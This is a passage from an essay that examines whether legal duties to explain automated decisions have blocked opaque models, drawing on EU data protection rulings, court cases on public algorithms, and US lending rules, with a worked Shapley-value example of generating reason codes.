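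Some lenders would have difficulty complying. If a lender retrains its network every night and discards the old version, it cannot rerun the model that refused last month's applicant. A model that uses thousands of traces of a person's web browsing may have accurate counterfactuals that are too long or too strange to use. A lender that buys scores from a company that refuses to answer questions about them has a problem even if the score is simple. In each case the lender could comply by changing how it stores, designs or buys its models, without giving up machine learning.

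Europe's data protection authorities had taken a similar position in joint guidelines finalised in 2018. They told organisations that complexity was no excuse for failing to inform people, and that a simple account of the criteria would be enough. Lawyers advising companies read the 2025 ruling in a similarly practical way. Arthur Cox recommends preparing a plain explanation of the process and the data, partly so that the company never has to disclose its algorithm, and does not suggest that anyone replace a model.

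### The fines and the drivers' cases

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and those drivers wanted to know what they had supposedly done. Drivers also asked how the two companies' software allocated work and set their pay. The court found that the companies had made solely automated decisions with significant effects and ordered them to explain these decisions. It rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding an explanation.

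In October 2023 a lower court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, which had built up at €4,000 a day, because it had not properly explained its decisions about two of the drivers. Uber and Ola had to explain their systems, but neither court told them to stop using the software.

The Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023. A customer had applied for a credit card on the bank's website, and the software rejected his application although he had a good credit rating elsewhere and a high regular income. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring method only in general terms and would not tell him what had counted against him. The authority concluded that he could not meaningfully challenge the refusal. It reduced the fine because the bank had admitted the breach and had started changing its procedures. The bank could continue to refuse applications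 automatically, but it had to explain the refusals.

In a very similar case in 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings and the company did not give them adequate reasons when they asked. The company cooperated and improved how it answered such requests, which again lowered the fine. The authority did not order it to withdraw the system.

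None of these systems counts as blocked or withdrawn under the test of whether the same system would have gone ahead had it been explainable, because all of them went ahead anyway. Opacity did cause the fines and penalties, since a proper answer would have avoided them, but that opacity was mostly secrecy. The Berlin bank was penalized because it would not give reasons, and nobody found that its model was too complex to explain.

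These cases all began with complaints about systems already in use, so they don't show how many projects company lawyers stopped early. They suggest, though, that a lawyer who advised against an opaque model purely for fear of Article 15 would have been overcautious. The two German fines total €792,000, and both authorities left the companies' automated refusals in place. A Dutch court did stop a government system, SyRI, in 2020, but it relied on the European Convention on Human Rights.

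### Adding a human reviewer

A company can try to avoid these duties by having an employee make the final decision. The decision is then no longer solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply, and it is doubtful at best that the company must still give meaningful information about the logic. The customer can still get a copy of their data under Article 15, but that copy does not explain the decision.

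This works only if the employee actually reviews the decision. In their 2018 guidelines, the data protection authorities warned companies against inventing human involvement. They expected a reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so someone who just clicks "confirm" on a list of refusals does not count.

The Uber litigation shows how uncertain the boundary is. Uber employees in Kraków reviewed suspected fraud before the company closed an account. In 2021 the court of first instance accepted this as human involvement and rejected most of the drivers' claims. Two years later the appeal court decided that the employees' role was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications they had, or that they had spoken to the drivers.

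The SCHUFA ruling makes it even harder to avoid Article 22 by involving a human reviewer. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case, even where a bank employee could formally have decided otherwise. A bank therefore can't take the score outside Article 22 by employing a loan officer if it follows the score regardless. How often reviewers overturn the software would be useful evidence, but a low rate could mean either that the reviewers are careless or that the software is usually right.

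A lender that refuses 1,000 people a day and spends ten minutes genuinely reviewing each refusal needs about 167 hours of work a day, or roughly 21 full-time reviewers. That may be affordable for mortgages but hardly for €10 phone contracts, which companies automate mainly to save money. A company that makes many low-value decisions will usually find it easier to generate an explanation with each refusal than to hire reviewers so that it doesn't have to give one.

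Human review also doesn't make the model clearer. An employee who sees only a neural network's score knows little more about the basis for it than the applicant does, and has to accept it, ignore it or judge the application from scratch. The GDPR therefore lets a lender use an opaque network without explaining its logic if a competent employee reviews the decisions, but requires a lender that runs the simple scorecard automatically to explain any refusal on request.

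### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One amendment would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, which currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions. Under the Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of the three existing exceptions applies.

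A phrase the Commission added to the contract exception matters more than the change of tone. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". A strict reader of the present law can argue that automation is never necessary for a loan, because an employee could assess almost any application by hand. The amendment would end that argument. The campaign group EDRi objects in *Beyond Simplification* that automated decisions could become the default for jobs, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

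The Council, which represents the member states, has been less keen than the Commission to change Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the Council's decision to drop the change from its first compromise draft. Later drafts returned to the article but kept the traditional "right not to be subject". Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that by May the added words about contracts survived only in a recital. He regrets this because he considers the clarification the most useful part of the Commission's rewrite. If that version is adopted, the legislators would again leave a disputed point about automated decisions to a recital, as they did with explanations in 2016.

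None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Rudl (2026) expects that in February, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 applies in its 2016 form.

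Making automation easier would not remove the duty to explain. The Commission and the Council of the EU both want to exempt some small, low-risk organisations from the notices required by Article 13. But the Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), withholds the exemption from anyone who makes automated decisions under Article 22.

A less prominent amendment could affect explanations more. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse Article 15 requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A refused customer usually wants the loan or the phone contract, or evidence for a lawsuit, and a company could call any of these another purpose. The June draft would instead require the company to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, which is much harder to show when someone only wants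 to know why they were refused.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU has also created a second right, in Article 86 of the AI Act. It lets a person ask an organisation to explain what part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits.

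Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank that has a competent loan officer review its neural network's output escapes Article 22, but it still bases its decision on that output, so it would have to give the applicant an explanation under the AI Act. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Fully automated refusals will therefore still fall mainly under the GDPR, and Article 86 will matter most for decisions that companies have moved out of Article 22's reach by adding a reviewer.

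The bank may find this explanation easier to give. The main elements of a decision could include the applicant's income, their existing debts, a poor score from the network, and the officer's reasons for following the score. The courts will have to decide whether the bank must also explain how the network arrived at the score. If they apply the reasoning from the Dun & Bradstreet case, the bank must, and counterfactuals would again be the obvious method.

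In practice, people should be able to rely on Article 86 from 2 December 2027. The AI Act originally had a general start date of 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the changes in June, and Barczentewicz gives December 2027 as the new date for the obligations on Annex III systems. The Commission had not proposed to postpone the section on remedies, which contains Article 86, so a lawyer could argue that the right has applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission did propose to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. If an applicant invoked the right before December 2027, the court would probably first have to decide whether it applied yet.

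## Public systems stopped by courts: was opacity the reason?

The companies that lost cases under the GDPR kept making automated decisions, but some governments have had to give up or change their software. A Dutch court struck down the law behind a fraud-detection system, and judges in the United States and Italy ruled against software that rated teachers, set care budgets and filled school posts. France's constitutional court limited what officials could automate, although no particular system was at issue. If a court has ever ended a system because nobody could explain it, that case should be among these.

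### SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, let Dutch authorities combine their records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A group of authorities, such as a city, the tax office and a benefits agency, asked the social affairs minister to compare their files, usually for one neighbourhood. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, property and housing. If the records suggested fraud, government analysts checked them and could file a risk report. The report stayed on a register for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

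The State gave the court only an outline of the method. Each sign of fraud carried points, with more for rarer signs, and the software picked out anyone whose total reached a threshold. Suppose a sudden jump in savings counted for 6 points, having several lock-up garages for 3, and the threshold was 8. The software would pick out someone with both signs but not someone with only one.

The State called this a "simple decision tree" and denied that SyRI used deep learning, which relies on many-layered neural networks. If so, SyRI was more like the credit scorecard than the neural network. But the State kept the real indicators and points secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court, in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), said it could not check the State's description without this information. It accepted, based on ministers'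 statements to parliament, that SyRI was not using deep learning, although the law allowed it. The Next Web's headline, *Court orders moratorium on black box AI that detects welfare fraud* (2020), is right about the secrecy but suggests a more complicated model than the State described.

The court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and lets a state interfere with it only as far as necessary. It agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify linking records, but objected mainly that neither the judges nor the people affected could verify how SyRI selected anyone. A person could hardly contest a risk report without knowing what had triggered it. Outsiders could not check for discrimination either, and the authorities had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas.

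Secrecy was a main reason for the ruling, but publishing the model might not have saved SyRI. The court also objected that the law allowed the use of a very large amount of data and required no independent check on whether each project needed it, and publication would not have fixed either fault. The State might also have been able to keep the model secret, because the court suggested that other legal safeguards could have made up for the secrecy. It refused to order the State to disclose the model to the claimants.

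The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, so this case counts as a withdrawal. The authorities had run only five projects under the 2014 law, and the claimants argued that these had not produced results.

### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

From 2011 the Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model estimated how much more or less a teacher's students improved on standardised tests than the state average. It then divided this estimate by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A teacher whose students improved 3 points less than the state average, with a standard error of 1.49, would score −2.01 and fall into the lowest of five categories. With a standard error of 1.51, the same teacher would score −1.99 and fall into the next category up.

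A teacher could lose their job over the difference. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' union sued.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), refused to dismiss the union's claim that the school district had denied teachers due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. The union's expert had failed to reproduce the scores, despite having much better access to the code than any teacher would get. The scores also depended on one another, so to correct one teacher's score, the school district would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have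 changed other scores. The school district told teachers that, for this reason, it would not correct individual errors.

The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. Their urine samples no longer existed, and an appeal court held that the controllers had a right to test them independently. Teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores. The judge thought the Constitution could stop the district from firing teachers on the basis of a secret calculation, though it could not force SAS to reveal its code.

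The union lost its other claims. It had argued that EVAAS was biased against some teachers and too erratic to be a rational measure of their work. The judge replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so the district could use a crude model but probably could not fire teachers over one they could not check. The ruling separates opacity from inaccuracy more clearly than any of the other cases.

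The system was no longer in active use when the court ruled. The district had dropped its contract with SAS in 2016, although it was still considering EVAAS among its options. The judge decided only that the due process claim could go to trial, and the two sides settled before trial. In the settlement, which Education Week (2017) reported that October, the district agreed not to fire teachers over value-added scores that they could not verify. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, this ended the practice in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

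Opacity was more clearly the reason in Houston than in SyRI, because disclosing the contractor's calculations could have satisfied the settlement. The obstacle was again secrecy, but disclosure would have been more complicated than publishing a points table, because a teacher checking one score would also have needed test records for other teachers' students.

A year before the Houston opinion, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a model that was just as secret. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting re-arrest. Loomis objected that he could not examine the formula. In *State v. Loomis*, the court upheld his sentence, noting that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. Wisconsin judges could keep using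 COMPAS if they did not let it decide the sentence and the reports carried written warnings. One warning had to state that the company withheld how COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret.

The Houston judge cited *Loomis* in a footnote and described the risk score in that case as a "non-determinative factor". Houston's lawyers had similarly argued that a hearing officer might or might not consider a teacher's score. The judge did not believe them, because the district had set a target for removing teachers with low scores. The courts disagreed less about secrecy than about how much the score influenced the decision.

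That distinction is hard to enforce. A judge who reads that a defendant is high risk may not know how much the label affected the sentence, and a written warning does not help the defendant find an error in the formula. In *Loomis*, the demand for an explanation changed the paperwork that accompanied COMPAS scores, but it did not change the model or its use.

### Idaho's care budgets

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for many disabled adults to live at home instead of in institutions. Idaho set each person's yearly budget with a spreadsheet. For one woman, the spreadsheet started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. Like the credit scorecard, the calculation was a list of additions and subtractions that anyone with the full table could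 follow.

The people who received the budgets did not have the table. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho represented them, and its *Class Action Complaint* alleged that the state had cut some budgets by up to 42% without explanation and that the state itself called its budget methods secrets. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets until it gave proper notice. According to Willamette Law Online's summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a notice must include the reasons for the action.

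The lawsuit then exposed other defects in the spreadsheet. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the US District Court for the District of Idaho examined how officials had built it. They started with 3,512 records, but missing and implausible data, including one budget of $24 million, left only 733 that their software could use. State employees estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little money. When the state still let staff reconsider disputed budgets, staff raised 62% of those budgets. The state had never checked whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily.

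The judge ruled that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process. He also found the appeals unfair, partly because of a copyrighted booklet that assessors used to score each person's abilities and behaviour. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing, so they had no way to prove a scoring mistake. The publisher feared copying would ruin its product, but the judge thought a court order limiting who could see the relevant pages would mostly solve that problem.

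ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016) dates the ruling to March 2016. In a separate partial settlement, the state agreed to let participants and the public inspect its budget methods. The settlement therefore dealt with most of the secrecy, but the judge still required the state to improve the tool and test it regularly.

By the attribution test, bad data made the tool unlawful. Even if people had fully understood how the spreadsheet set their budgets, those budgets would still have been too small to live on. But the demand for an explanation still mattered, because people might not have found the bad data without fighting for one.

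Idaho has found replacing its bad model much harder than disclosing it. A full settlement later in 2016 required the state to develop a new system. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still had no fair replacement in 2024, when the court appointed a special master (an outside expert who oversees compliance) to speed up the work.

### Italy's teacher assignments

Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign and transfer teachers during a large hiring campaign that began in 2015. The algorithm sent some teachers to distant provinces even though the provinces they had chosen had vacancies. The ministry defended it as a mathematical version of its own directives. By that description, it was a set of assignment rules that were not learned from data, so the ministry should have been able to explain it easily.

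In September 2016, officials at an Italian ministry refused to disclose an algorithm's source code. A teachers' union challenged the refusal before TAR Lazio, the regional administrative court in Rome, in a case published as *Diritto di accesso all'algoritmo*. The following year, the court ordered the ministry to hand over the code.

Other teachers contested the assignments themselves. One group from the Bari hiring lists wanted posts in the subjects where they had the most experience. The ministry had offered such posts to teachers hired in a later round. After losing in Rome, the group appealed to the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court. It ruled for them in April 2019 and held that the rule inside an algorithm must be knowable (Desantis 2019, *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*).

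The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* gives the fullest version of this requirement. Officials and the people affected must be able to find out who created the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it. The judges rejected commercial confidentiality as an excuse, reasoning that companies that supply software for official decisions accept the transparency those decisions require.

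The Italian judges overrode the secrecy but welcomed the use of software, whereas the Texas judge in the Houston case was prepared to overturn the district's policy and let SAS keep its secrets. The Italian judges said that authorities should generally be encouraged to automate repetitive tasks such as assigning posts, because software is faster and leaves less room for carelessness or dishonesty by officials. They also saw no reason in principle to exclude decisions that involve discretion from automation.

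In May 2019, the lower court took a stricter view of the same transfers. It held that a decision without reasons undermines the right to a legal defence, because neither the person affected nor a judge can follow how the authority reached it (TAR Lazio, 2019).

Opacity was an explicit ground in these cases, but not the only problem. The December judgment describes the transfer algorithm as unknown, and also as faulty because it ignored teachers' preferences despite the vacancies. Even if the ministry had published the algorithm, the teachers would still have been in the wrong provinces and had reason to sue. The rulings allowed the ministry to assign teachers by software, as long as it could explain the version it used.

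### The French limit on self-revising algorithms

In 2018 France updated its data protection law to fit the GDPR and allowed officials to base some individual decisions entirely on an algorithm. Senators challenged the change, arguing that a self-learning algorithm could revise the rules it applied, so officials would not know the basis of their own decisions. Unlike the litigants in the other cases, they were worried about machine learning itself.

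France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), upheld the law with conditions. Officials must tell people when an algorithm made a decision and describe the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If they cannot describe these without revealing a protected secret, they may not base a decision solely on the algorithm. When someone appeals to the authority, officials must reconsider the case without relying on the algorithm alone. They may not fully automate decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

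The court also required the authority to understand the system well enough to explain to a person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it handled their case. The authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

The ban on self-revision does not cover every system that learns from data. It does not apply if a benefits office trains a neural network on old cases, tests it and then leaves it unchanged, because the network's rules were created in training and are not revised while it is in use. If the office retrains the network each year and approves each new version, it has probably supplied the necessary control and validation. If an official makes the final decision with the network's help, the decision does not rest on the algorithm alone.

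The duty to explain in detail is a bigger obstacle to a fully automated network, because publishing the weights would not satisfy it. The ruling does not settle whether a counterfactual would be enough or whether a court would want an account of how the network used the person's circumstances to reach its decision.

The court was reviewing a law, so it had no system to stop. Any effect would be on projects that officials redesigned or never proposed. Secrecy has remained a concern in its later cases. In a 2020 case, a students' union challenged the confidentiality of universities' admissions methods, and the court required universities to publish their criteria after admissions closed and to indicate how far they had used algorithms (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023).

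In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about checking airline passengers' records for signs of terrorism or serious crime. EU law required authorities to compare the records with criteria set in advance, and the court held that this excluded machine learning systems that could change the criteria without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI could make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective legal remedy.

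This ruling came closer than any of the others to rejecting AI for its complexity rather than its secrecy. But the judges were interpreting the phrase "pre-determined criteria", not shutting down a self-learning system already screening passengers. As in France, the ban may not cover a model that stays fixed after training, although the point about legal remedies would still apply.

### Secrecy, complexity and the models courts have seen

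The four systems that courts ended or restricted after lawsuits were, as far as anyone could establish, a points system, a statistical model, a spreadsheet and a set of assignment rules. Their owners had kept all of them at least partly secret. No judge found that any of them was too complex to understand, although the Dutch court could not rule this out for SyRI.

Disclosure would probably have been enough to save the system in Houston. But in The Hague it would have left the objections about excessive data, and in Idaho and Italy it would have confirmed that the software was producing bad results. Governments may sometimes keep a model secret because inspection would reveal its defects.

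In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the transparency group Civio the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had found that the program was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. BOSCO applies eligibility rules set out in law, so programmers can read how it reaches a result. The court did not order the government to stop using the program.

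These cases don't show that courts would tolerate a complex model, because the models they reviewed were mostly simple. *Loomis* shows that courts can accept even a secret model if its output is only advisory. The judges' reasons are a better guide to the role of opacity than the number of cases.

The Houston standard would be the easiest for a neural network to meet. The judge was concerned with whether SAS had calculated each score correctly, using its own method and the right data. Teachers who had the network's weights and all the inputs could check that by running it again, without understanding why it produced the score. The Dutch court wanted to know whether SyRI discriminated, which an independent tester could partly establish by comparing results across groups. Italian officials would have more trouble, because nobody can readily translate 12,601 weights into a legal rule. French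 officials would have to explain an automated result to the person it affected.

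## Lending and bank model rules: did they keep machine learning out?

Courts have mostly ruled on simple models that their owners kept secret. Lending is a better test of whether complexity keeps a model from being used, because lenders have long been able to use neural networks and US law has required them to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Amodei calls this kind of duty a legal blocker in mortgage assessment. Bank supervisors also expect banks to show that their models are sound, so a bank might avoid a neural network even if it could explain every refusal.

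### Reasons for the applicant, evidence for the supervisor

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. In 1976 Congress added a requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit, to make discrimination harder to hide and to let applicants learn what had counted against them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score.

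Lenders usually comply by giving reason codes, short standard phrases such as "proportion of balances to credit limits is too high". In their official commentary on Regulation B, regulators advise against listing more than four reasons and do not expect a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The EU's Court of Justice asked for more in the Dun & Bradstreet case. US lenders must still give the actual reasons, and the duty covers every lender, bank or not.

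SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011, was meant to protect banks from their own bad models, including those used for trading and setting aside capital. The Federal Reserve made "effective challenge" the guiding principle, meaning that objective, informed people should look for a model's limitations and be able to get it changed. The OCC (2011) asked banks to evaluate a model's conceptual soundness, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened.

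Conceptual soundness is the hardest part to check for a neural network. A validator, the bank employee who checks a model before the bank uses it, can read a scorecard and see that points fall as borrowing rises. With a neural network, the validator can only check the training data, test the predictions on new customers and plot how the output moves as one input changes. The 2011 guidance did not mention machine learning, so each bank had to decide how much understanding was enough.

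If a validator rejected a neural network for this reason, probably nobody outside the bank would know. Banks rarely publish their validation reports, and US law keeps supervisors' examination findings confidential. So the lack of public refusals is much weaker evidence about SR 11-7 than about the GDPR, where authorities announce their fines.

### Finding the reasons without opening the network

Suppose a neural network scores loan applicants from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer. The refused applicant scores 0.40. To find out why, the lender picks a reference applicant who was approved with a score of 0.70. To keep the arithmetic short, the two people differ only in income and card utilisation, the share of their card limits in use. The lender runs the network on both of them and on two invented people who mix their characteristics:

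| Card utilisation | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's | Reference applicant's | 0.70 |
| Refused applicant's | Reference applicant's | 0.55 |
| Reference applicant's | Refused applicant's | 0.60 |
| Refused applicant's | Refused applicant's | 0.40 |

The lender now has to divide the gap of 0.30 between utilisation and income. If it changes utilisation first, the score falls by 0.15, and changing income then takes off another 0.15. If it changes income first, the score falls by 0.10, and changing utilisation then takes off another 0.20. The order matters because heavy card use lowers this network's score more when income is low.

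The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way round this problem in 1953, for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the people who had contributed to them. His method averages each contribution over every possible order:

utilisation: ½ × (−0.15 − 0.20) = −0.175

income: ½ × (−0.10 − 0.15) = −0.125

The two figures add up to the full gap of −0.30. The lender's letter would give high card utilisation as the main reason and income as the second. SHAP applies the same idea to models with many inputs.

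The lender needed only four outputs from the network and never examined its weights, so it could have done the same with an outside supplier's secret model. The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of inputs, and the 23 inputs in the FICO records allow about 8.4 million combinations. Software therefore samples some of the possible input orders or uses shortcuts suited to a particular kind of model.

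A different reference applicant could reverse the ranking of the reasons. Suppose the lender picks someone who scores 0.65, with a higher income than the first reference applicant but card utilisation almost as high as the refused applicant's. Changing only utilisation to the refused applicant's level lowers the score to 0.60, and changing only income lowers it to 0.45. The method therefore assigns −0.05 to utilisation and −0.20 to income. Income is now the main reason, although the network and the refused applicant haven't changed.

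Scorecards have the same problem. The commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. These averages differ, so two lenders with identical scorecards can lawfully send the same person different reasons. Regulators also accept other methods that produce substantially similar results. They had points tables in mind, but a Shapley calculation that uses one of those averages as its reference is similar.

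When a network has hundreds of inputs, the effect of one factor can also be split among several of them. Suppose the lender had used seven closely related measures of card use, and the −0.175 were divided evenly among them. Each would get −0.025, and income would move to the top of the letter even though card use had lowered the applicant's score more. The lender can avoid this by adding up the contributions of related inputs before ranking them. It also has to watch for invented applicants who are very unlikely to exist, because a network's score for a combination of inputs absent from its training data may mean little.

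### Does the law block an opaque mortgage model?

Neither the act nor Regulation B bans any type of model. In 2020 staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had taken over responsibility for Regulation B, wrote that the rules were flexible enough for lenders to use AI. They pointed out that a lender may cite a factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

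Two years later, under new leadership, the bureau was less encouraging. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must state specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In a footnote, it warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

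That footnote is the best support for Amodei in the US rules, but lenders can often carry out the check it calls for. The four scores in the example are exact. When software samples from millions of combinations, the lender can sample more and see whether the reasons change. It can also rerun the model with better values for the factors named in the letter and confirm that the score rises. LIME is harder to defend, because the simple model it fits around each applicant may disagree with the network.

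In a second circular, from September 2023, the CFPB told lenders not to choose the closest reason on its sample form if it was not the real one. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history". This makes unusual data equally awkward to use in a machine learning model or a points table, because the lender has to tell customers what counted against them.

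Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies on compliance, gives similar advice. In *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026), he warns that a lender can't tell a refused applicant "The AI said so" and then call the system a black box. He is describing a lender that never worked out the reasons for its refusal, but one that had run the Shapley calculation would have reasons to put in the letter.

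In 2019, customers of the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, complained that it offered wives much lower credit limits than their husbands and that staff could not explain why. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants. In 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination, although it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, and Goldman continued to issue the card.

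Amodei's claim is therefore too strong for a neural network with a fixed list of inputs. US law restricts what a lender can put in the letter, but a lender using such a network can write one that complies. His claim is more plausible for the frontier models his company builds. If one of them reads a whole mortgage file of payslips, bank statements and emails, it is not obvious which parts to replace with a reference applicant's values, and the model may assess the same file differently on another day. A lender could remove one document at a time and see how the decision changes, but it would struggle to show that the reasons it gave were accurate.

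US mortgage lenders also have a reason to keep old scoring models that has little to do with explanation. For many years, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy a large share of US mortgages, required lenders to use an old version of the FICO score. They also supply underwriting software that most of these lenders use. A lender that preferred its own neural network would still have had to meet the two companies' requirements to sell them its loans.

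### What lenders did with machine learning

In 2018 Equifax, one of the three large US credit agencies, launched a neural network for credit scoring in which each input could push the score in only one direction. An ordinary neural network might raise the score as card utilisation goes from nothing to 10% and lower it after that, so the explanation "utilisation too high" would mislead some applicants.

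One way to guarantee this is to code every input so that higher means safer, and allow no negative weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a curve that only rises, so a customer who improves any input can't lose points for it. The lender finds the reason codes by calculating how much the score would rise if each input took its best value, then reports the inputs with the largest gaps.

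This is a clear case of redesign, because Equifax promoted the network for its ability to produce reason codes. The constraint prevents the network from learning real patterns that change direction, such as an input that raises the score up to a point and then lowers it. The network is still not interpretable in Rudin's sense, because the effect of each input depends on the others and nobody could add up the score by hand.

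Upstart, a US company that arranges loans for banks and credit unions, used more complex models. By 2020 they included more than 1,600 variables, among them education and employment. In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a "no-action letter", a statement that the bureau did not intend to take action against it over discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2019 the bureau reported that, in Upstart's own tests, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower.

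The arrangement eventually slowed Upstart down. In 2022 it wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the CFPB asked for time to review them. Upstart asked the bureau to end the letter so that it could change the model without waiting, and the bureau agreed. The letter concerned discrimination, so this is not a case of opacity delaying a model. By 2024 software handled about nine in ten of Upstart's loans from start to finish, and the banks that made the loans were subject to SR 11-7 or similar guidance from their own supervisors.

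Affirm, which lends to shoppers at the checkout, has since moved further from the points table. *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the company's new model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. It learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history, and it has approved people whom Affirm's earlier models declined, including some with no FICO score. Affirm will find reason codes harder to write than Equifax did, because standard forms have no phrase for a pattern across several events, such as missing a payment soon after opening two accounts.

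Lenders that rely on post hoc explanations need to know whether the explanations are accurate. FinRegLab, a financial technology research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested tools from seven companies, along with free software, on models that predicted credit card defaults. For each refused applicant, a tool listed the features that appeared to have driven the refusal. The researchers then changed those features and measured how much the prediction changed. If the tool had picked the right features, changing them should affect the prediction more than changing features chosen at random.

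Some tools passed this test on complex models as well as simple ones, but none was best at everything, and the results depended on how people set the tools up. Two tools could also name different features for the same refusal without either being wrong. For example, a person's card balance and the share of their limit in use rise together, so either can indicate the same problem. The study, which FinRegLab published in 2022 and extended in 2023, supports relying on a tool only if the lender has tested it on its own model.

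When a lender has given inaccurate reasons for refusing a loan, the authorities have asked for better procedures. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its automated underwriting. The state mainly alleged that the models disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, but it also objected to inaccurate refusal notices. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test and document its models, and it could keep using algorithms to make loans.

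Banks' experience with card fraud suggests that the duty to give reasons did hold back neural networks in lending for a time. US banks have used neural networks to spot stolen cards since the early 1990s, while scorecards remained standard for deciding who got a card. SR 11-7 applied to both fraud and lending models, but Regulation B does not normally require a letter giving reasons when software stops a suspicious payment. But fraud detection also benefits more from a network that learns quickly, because fraud patterns change within weeks and a bank soon learns which payments were fraudulent.

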